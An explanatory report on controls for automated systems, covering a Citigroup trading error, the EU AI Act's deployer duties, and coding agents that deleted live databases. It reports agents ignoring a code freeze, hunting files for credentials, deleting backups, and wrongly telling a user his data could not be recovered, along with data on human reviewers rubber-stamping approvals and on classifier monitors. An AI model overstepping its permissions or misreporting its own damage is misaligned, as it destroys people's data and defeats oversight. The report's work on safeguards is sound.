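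The trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces scheduled over the whole day. Other automatic controls suspended most of these orders as they ran. At 9:07 the trader noticed a strange figure in a separate risk system, and at 9:10, after several attempts, cancelled the order. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

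The teams monitoring trading did not help stop the order. The usual monitoring desk had handed over to another team at 8:48 because staff were on leave, and that team did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

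Automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion (94%) of the $444 billion. They would have stopped all of it if the London desk had had a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the error.

Even that limit is nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade, so a mistaken order for $3 billion would still pass. Hard limits have to be high enough for the largest legitimate order, so firms have to rely on warnings to catch smaller mistakes. Warnings are of little use if a person can dismiss hundreds at once, and companies that rely on approval prompts for coding agents have the same problem. ESMA now recommends that traders have to take a deliberate step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. This would probably have exposed Citigroup's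 error if the trader had been required to enter the total in dollars.

Firms also need to keep their limits up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order began. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. As with Alaska Airlines' longer greasing intervals, the change had a reasonable purpose but became a lasting weakness because no one had to justify keeping it. The missing data feed also prevented the warning about the order's total size from showing that size. A safer system would have blocked the order until it could calculate the total.

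The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million altogether, more than the mistake had cost. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had found weaknesses too. The firm had fixed most of the issues its auditors raised, but despite the regulators' warnings, no one had copied to London a limit that had existed in New York for nine years.

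### Ten firms in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money, none of which had just had an accident. All ten had adequate automatic controls on their orders, and many ran these controls on an internal server that orders could not bypass. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades.

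The firms' supervision and paperwork were weaker. Some firms' yearly self-assessments left out whole parts of the standard, such as outsourcing. Some compliance staff did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge the people running them, and some firms had never written down what counted as a material change. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company to simulate the algorithms' behavior, and in some cases did not understand well how the company had developed them.

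This pattern makes sense, because a firm that trades with its own money loses that money when an order limit fails, while a poor self-assessment costs it nothing until a regulator reads it. The finding about limits is encouraging but not conclusive. The FCA worked from documents, data and meetings, and Knight's staff had also concluded from their own review that their controls complied. The FCA asked two of the firms to attest that they would make progress, and by September 2025 it had sent no follow-up data requests, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

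In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, reported that some firms were still setting unreasonable capital and credit thresholds without documenting their reasons, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

### Limits for actions that have no price

Some of this would transfer easily to AI agents. A retailer could cap its refund agent at $50 per refund and $2,000 an hour, and block a second refund on the same order. The hourly cap is necessary because 1,000 wrong refunds of $49 would each pass the per-refund cap but cost $49,000 in total. The software that enforces the caps should sit between the agent and the payment system, where the agent cannot change it and customers cannot send it messages.

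Trading is unusually easy to control, though. Every order has a price and a size, so an automated check can flag $444 billion as too much without any information about why someone wanted to sell. Orders also use a standard format, so a firm can practically put one checkpoint in front of the exchange, whereas an AI agent may use email, databases and websites, each with its own kinds of action. And a firm can usually reverse a bad trade by trading the other way, even if this is expensive, but it can't restore a deleted file that had no backup.

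Many harmful actions by an agent involve no amount to check. When the toilet-paper company's agent told a customer that the price would more than double, its message looked like any other reply. Counting actions can catch some mistakes, such as an agent changing 10,000 customer records in an hour when it normally changes ten. But it would miss a single command that deletes the whole database, because that counts as one action.

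Where an action can't usefully be limited by size, a deployer can instead restrict which actions the agent may take. FINRA's guidance suggests that firms may need to track what autonomous agents do and restrict which systems they can reach, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). But an agent without permission to delete records can't make legitimate deletions either.

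Deployers can also slow the agent down. Citigroup's trader had 14 minutes to notice the mistake because the algorithm was spreading its sales over a day, and an algorithm that sold everything immediately could have done far more damage. A retailer could likewise hold every deletion for 24 hours so that anyone could cancel it. This would work for deletions and large payments, which can usually wait, but not for answers to customers who want a reply within seconds.

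## Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 26 contains most of the EU AI Act's rules for deployers. They are far more general than the EU's trading rules, which can be as precise as requiring an alert within five seconds because they cover a single industry. The AI Act covers uses as different as exam marking and medical devices. Its rules for deployers were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them days before that date, so no deployer has had to follow them yet.

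Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. A stand-alone system is normally high-risk if it is meant for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery into the same group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, but the articles it has to draw on are about providers and do not include Article 26. A factory that runs an AI-controlled robot will therefore get its duties from other laws, such as workplace safety law, just as the keeper of a German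 shuttle gets them from road law.

### The duties one by one

*Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online, first requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a recruitment system exclude CVs in Polish, the deployer must keep Polish CVs out of it.

The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a clerk who spots an error can do little about it if stopping the system requires a director's permission. Article 26 does not set a supervision ratio or require a specific qualification, whereas German road law requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's certificate. A single qualification would make little sense for a law that covers both hospitals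 and banks.

A deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. An agent's input data could include the job descriptions or policy pages it reads, so this requirement is the closest Article 26 comes to a maintenance duty.

Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use without waiting for harm to occur. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

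After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination can therefore count even if nobody is physically hurt.

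Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, whereas German keepers must delete their inspection reports after six months. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may control very few of them, so its contract should give it access to the logs.

Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at work. If an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial law.

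Article 26 does not mention updates, so a deployer has no express duty to repeat its tests when the provider replaces the model, unless the instructions for use require it. This omission is serious for agents because a new model can suddenly change their behaviour.

### The articles that Article 26 depends on

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and allow the deployer to monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, so most providers will have to judge for themselves what a log must contain to serve as evidence.

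The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties for human oversight. A provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

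Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The provider normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must make this report itself. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, expect the cause to be hard to establish for agents, because harm may come from the model, its tools and the deployer's settings acting together.

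A deployer can also become a provider and take on all of a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that subscribes to a general-purpose assistant and uses it to rank job applicants has changed the assistant's purpose if the supplier did not intend it for such uses. The company must then meet the requirements for risk management and technical documentation and assess whether the system conforms to the Act, even though it has never seen the system's inner workings.

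The 2026 amendments require the original supplier to help such a company by sharing documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make this exemption harder to use. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk from the start unless its supplier consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible. Whether the company is a deployer or a provider may therefore depend on its supplier's documents, so it should read them before uploading any CVs.

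Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who may be affected, what could go wrong, and what they will do if it does. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers. Systems for critical infrastructure are also exempt, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may assess rights more rigorously.

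Under Article 99, a deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. A company with 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million used to face a maximum of €15 million and now faces €3 million, which is still more than Cruise paid in fines after the collision in San Francisco.

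Article 99's list of fines leaves out Article 27, so penalties for skipping a rights assessment will depend mainly on national law. The exception is a deployer in the same corporate group as the provider of both the system and its general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office, rather than national authorities, generally supervises these deployers and can fine them for breaking any part of the Act that applies to them.

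### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It sets these dates for Article 26 and the other high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
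| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not yet set up their authorities. These are good reasons to postpone the duties of providers, who need the standards to show that their products comply, but weaker reasons to postpone those of deployers. A company can keep logs for six months or tell applicants that it uses AI without a European standard, although it still needs instructions from a provider that knows what they must contain.

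The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model went on sale. A company that buys a recruitment system in 2029 could have no duties under Article 26 if another customer bought the same unchanged system in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

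It is unclear how long the exemption will last for agents. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design, most agents will lose the exemption within months. If it doesn't, an agent could remain exempt for years while its behaviour changes repeatedly. The rule also gives providers a reason to put off improvements that would end the exemption.

### What binds deployers now

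A few parts of the Act already apply to deployers. Since February 2025, the Act has banned them from practices such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned them from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Deployers must also support the AI literacy of staff who use AI systems. Article 4 originally required deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that these staff had sufficient literacy. Since July 2026, deployers have only had to take measures to support that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course would probably satisfy this duty, though it might not prepare staff to oversee an agent that controls payments.

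Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' piece of the same title. A retailer that buys a refund agent would rarely do any of these things, so its own duties under the Act are currently very light.

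The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on the subject "only preliminary at this stage". The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline. Data-protection law, employment law and contracts continue to apply in the meantime.

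### An agent that screens job applicants

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) groups agents by what they do and which laws that triggers. For example, an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III.

Suppose a logistics company receives 10,000 applications a year and buys such an agent, which first went on sale in 2028 and so has no exemption. The provider's instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection that the agent proposes. If it proposes 8,000 and each review takes three minutes, the work takes 400 hours a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. The company would have to do roughly the following:

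| Duty | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | Uses the agent only for the languages and types of job that the provider lists |
| Oversight | Trains two recruiters and lets them overturn any rejection or switch the agent off |
| Input data | Removes irrelevant criteria, such as a driving licence for a desk job |
| Monitoring | Compares the rejection rates of different groups each month, as the instructions require |
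| Logs | Keeps records of the agent's rankings for at least six months |
| Information | Tells the works council and affected staff before the agent starts, and tells applicants that the company uses it |

In March 2029 a recruiter notices that the agent gives low rankings to people with career breaks, most of whom are women. The company has reason to suspect discrimination, so it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authority without waiting for a statistical study. If the agent's rankings have already led the company to reject women unlawfully, this is probably a serious incident, which it must report immediately.

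Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. If a company rejects a job applicant in August 2028 and keeps her logs for only six months, it will delete them in February 2029. She may want to know after that whether the AI agent caused the rejection, so a careful employer would keep logs at least until applicants can no longer sue.

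Article 27 would require a city council using the same agent to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it does not require one from the company. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this narrow scope, and it is hard to see why a rejected applicant should have less protection because the employer is private. They also doubt that one-off or periodic assessments suit agents whose behaviour keeps changing.

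A simpler agent might be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, which could include booking interviews. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so an agent that ranks applicants will not qualify. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the exemption could prove narrower than many providers expect.

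### A coding agent with access to a company's servers

A software company might let an agent write code, test it and install it on its servers, with permission to change the live customer database. Annex III does not list software development. Nannini and colleagues' entry for coding agents includes the Act's transparency rules and an EU law on the security of digital products, but no high-risk category.

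Article 26 does not require the company to keep a log, to have someone ready to stop this agent, or to report the loss if the agent deletes the database. Other laws cover some of this. For example, if the company has lost personal data, it must normally notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours. But that duty concerns the data, and the company does not have to tell others who might deploy the same agent what the agent did.

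A coding agent might become high-risk if its use changes, for example if a company also used it to evaluate programmers' performance or made it a safety component of an electricity grid. Borderline cases are common. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses.

The Act treats the two agents differently because it classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's risks depend heavily on its tools and permissions. The recruitment agent faces the stricter rules even though it may only be able to write to a list that a human reviews. The Act's approach has some logic, because a rejected applicant has no say in how the employer uses AI, while a software company has a strong incentive to protect its own database. But Knight Capital also had a strong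 incentive to be careful, and the software company's customers would lose their data too. It would be sensible to also require logs and a stop function for agents that have permission to make irreversible changes to other people's data.

### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's oversight measures

Gardhouse and colleagues' most important criticism of Article 26 is that its monitoring duty requires only "passive observation" and suspension when risks arise. Providers must design human oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but on this reading deployers need not carry them out. If that were correct, the logistics company could ignore the instruction to review every rejection, as long as a competent recruiter watched the agent and suspended it when something looked dangerous.

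The text of the Act does not support such a strong claim. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to the instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 14 refers to measures for the deployer to implement. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that implementing those measures is not optional. The logistics company would therefore break Article 26(1) if it skipped the reviews, and could be fined.

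Gardhouse and colleagues recognise that the provider's instructions are binding, but they argue more narrowly that this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. This argument is stronger. Deployers need only take "appropriate" measures, and what they must do depends heavily on what the provider writes. A provider may avoid writing strict instructions because it wants to sell its product. If it writes only that the customer should ensure suitable human oversight, there is almost nothing to enforce.

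A provider worried about liability may instead require more oversight than deployers can carry out. Suppose it requires a human to check every action of an agent that takes 5,000 actions an hour. At five seconds per check, the deployer would need seven people working without a break. Few deployers would hire that many, so most would be in breach from the first day, and the provider could blame them for anything that went wrong. The Commission could help by stating in its guidelines on Article 26 that oversight measures in the instructions for use are binding, and by asking providers to show that a real deployer can carry them out.

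Gardhouse and colleagues are more persuasive about agents. Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing and stop it safely. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the event that should trigger it, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which no longer exists once an agent has emailed 8,000 rejections. These problems affect the provider's design as much as the deployer's conduct, and a stricter Article 26 would not solve them.

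### The overseer's position and the deployer's freedom

Naming a human overseer can also do harm if that person is blamed for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the human protects the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects its driver. If the logistics company cut the recruiters' time from three minutes per rejection to 15 seconds, they would miss unfair rejections that would still be recorded under their names.

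Article 26 gives human overseers some protection, since deployers must ensure they have authority and "the necessary support". A recruiter who has 15 seconds to review each case arguably has neither the support nor any practical authority, so the company has broken its duty even if the recruiter also made a mistake. The Act's fines also fall on the company. But nothing in Article 26 stops an employer from disciplining the recruiter, and investigators will discover the lack of time only if they ask how long each review took. Companies should record the review time with each decision.

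There are still good reasons to leave deployers free to organise oversight. A provider may have thousands of customers and cannot know whether each has a night shift, a works council or staff who speak the applicants' languages. A rule that suits a bank could be impossible for a company with ten employees to follow. Fixed staffing numbers also fail when many systems need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut.

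The freedom becomes a problem when nobody defines what the oversight has to achieve. Providers could set targets for it, such as a maximum time for a person to stop the agent or a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. The logistics company could then decide whether to meet the target with more recruiters, fewer applications per day or better software, and an inspector could check whether it had succeeded.

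### Colorado's law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, with duties for deployers similar to those in Articles 26 and 27. The law covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions such as hiring. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, deployers would have had to take reasonable care and assess the impact of their systems every year. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* also lists risk-management programmes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

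Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined xAI's side in April 2026. Three days later a judge paused enforcement, according to LawFuel. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 law never took effect. The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so neither law will bind deployers in Colorado in December 2026. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties to disclose and to keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. An employer that rejects someone with the help of a covered tool will have 30 days to describe the tool's role, as CFO Dive reports. The rejected applicant will therefore learn that software was involved, but the law will not require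 the employer to check regularly whether that software discriminates, a kind of duty that the EU has only delayed.

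## Coding agents that deleted live data, and guidance for the companies that run them

A coding agent with access to a live database can destroy customers' records with one wrong command. The EU AI Act does not generally require companies to report such accidents, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists and from customers who complained in public. These accounts can show how an accident happened but not how common such accidents are, because developers seldom post about sessions that went well.

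### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds apps from customers' plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

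The agent still had write access to the live database despite the freeze and the instruction. Revoking that access would have enforced the freeze regardless of what the agent did.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He tried a rollback anyway and it worked, as Vanlightly recounts on a technology blog. Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to the news site The Stack. Lemkin didn't know he had a working backup, but he would have found out by doing one practice restore beforehand. The episode is also a good reason not to let an agent assess the damage it has caused.

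Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced separate databases and safer rollbacks, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. With separate databases, the agent works on a test copy, so a wrong deletion destroys only that copy. Replit, the provider, was better placed to build this separation than Lemkin, the deployer, because the service is meant for people who may never have managed a database.

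### Amazon's outage and the argument about its cause

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate" a system that customers used. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. One of the newspaper's four unnamed sources said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

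Amazon replied that the cause was user error, saying that an engineer's role had the wrong access settings, which could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

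Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to an older Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a service used by AWS customers. Both denials could be true if something went wrong internally.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings rather than the agent. The distinction matters little for a deployer's duties, because setting permissions is the deployer's job. If Amazon's account is right, it had let an engineer's access grow wider than anyone intended, and the agent inherited the extra permissions. An agent looking for the quickest repair may use an unnecessary permission on its first day, even if an engineer has held it for years without using it.

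Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems. It had no such requirement before the incidents, according to The Decoder. This seems sensible, since a colleague who sees a few requests a week is more likely to read them than the person working with the agent all day.

### Two databases destroyed in 2026

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). The agent was made by Cursor, a software company, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in PocketOS's code. It used the key to reach the database and deleted the backups as well.

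On this account, PocketOS may have given the agent access to live data without meaning to, since an agent's permissions include every password and key it can find. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour among its own staff's agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that hit a login error and began searching through files for other credentials. The backups at PocketOS failed for a related reason, since the same agent could delete them.

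*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the other case, from July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent reported the error itself, and backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions, so a separate test database was not enough to prevent the loss, because the agent could reach both. If the agent's environment had not contained the live database's password, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

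Backups can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, and the backup did not work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

### Which duties would have helped

The table gives a rough judgement of what each precaution would have achieved in the four database and AWS cases.

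| Precaution | Replit | Amazon | PocketOS | July 2026 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Prevented the deletion | Prevented the outage | Prevented it, if the key could not delete data | Prevented it |
| Separate test and live systems | Prevented it | Little help, since the agent was working on a live service | Prevented it, if the code contained no live keys | Prevented it, if the agent had no live password |
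| Tested backups | Shown Lemkin that he could recover | Perhaps shortened the outage | Limited the loss, if the agent could not reach them | Limited the loss |
| Human approval | Prevented it, if software enforced it | Prevented it, if a colleague read the plan | Prevented it, if the reviewer noticed | Doubtful, since a reviewer could confuse the databases too |
| Manual stop function | Little help | Little help | Too slow | Little help |

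Narrow permissions are the best safeguard because they work even when the agent misunderstands its task and nobody is watching. However, an agent that can't change the live system also can't repair it if it fails overnight.

A manual stop function is the least effective safeguard because agents can delete data so quickly. In another case, Anthropic's coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, a developer who took 20 seconds to notice and press a button would lose more than 9,000 files. As in trading, the deployer has to either automate the stop or delay deletions.

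### How often people approve what an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's earlier figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share was 97% by August 2026.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026. Anthropic saw this as a gradual build-up of trust. In the text reproduced as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it added that some users may be changing a default that never suited them.

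Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the same study. They appear to move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is reasonable for edits that a developer can undo, but it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

Permanent exceptions weaken approval further. Anthropic found that in June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

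Human approval protects a database only if the reviewer rejects the wrong command. A reviewer who has approved 97 of the last 100 commands has learned to expect that the next one is fine, and may stop reading them. The company then has a record that a human approved the deletion, even though nobody considered whether it should happen.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless. If 97 of an agent's 100 requests are to list files or run tests, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous command.

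Careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate, so Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid participants, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. Participants blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

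The participants weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database, and developers may do better. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people approve nearly everything because they have checked it. If real reviewers were as inattentive, they would approve nearly nine in ten dangerous commands.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In a test of 1,053 commands, it blocked 937 (89%). Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, less than one percentage point more.

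Anthropic sells this product, and its other evidence is more mixed. In an earlier test, the checker missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

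Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviews are more likely to work if they are rare. A company could let the agent run tests freely, block it from deleting live data, and send only the few remaining risky actions to a second person.

### Singapore's framework for deployers

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched the first government framework written specifically for organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

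IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers four areas:

- **Limits.** Deployers should judge a task partly by whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. They should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and no write access to sensitive databases unless strictly necessary. Each agent should have its own identity, and its permissions should not exceed those of the person it works for.
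- **Accountable people.** Managers decide what agents may do, product teams test and monitor them, security teams set protections, and users report problems. Contracts should settle what outside providers must do. A human should approve irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions and payments.
- **Technical controls and monitoring.** Deployers should test the whole workflow, introduce agents gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and set alerts that can pause an agent. If the people who approve actions are unreachable, the system should refuse the action.
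- **Users.** Staff need to know what the agent can do, how it commonly fails and whom to contact. They should also keep enough skill to do essential work without it.

IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. That is the right lesson from the Replit incident, in which the agent ignored an instruction to freeze code changes. IMDA also wants a change of model to trigger a review, which Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require.

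Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would not have helped Amazon, because the engineer's own permissions were too broad. Amazon needed the stricter rule of giving the agent only the permissions its task required. At PocketOS, a key that expired after each task would have been useless to an agent that found it later. IMDA recommends such time limits.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which automates office software, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical it was for a human to review them. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, on its own. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to live systems and permissions. That last restriction would have prevented all four accidents in the table.

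The case study on Tencent, the Chinese technology company, is less reassuring because a user's approval of a shell command can remain valid permanently for that project or command. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval, which should help reviewers. The software asks again if a later command looks suspicious, so the protection depends on that check detecting the danger.

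IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since few refusals and fast answers may mean that reviewers are no longer reading the requests. Response time is the more useful measure, because a low refusal rate may only mean that the agent is behaving well. Testing reviewers with a few planted dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, would be better still.

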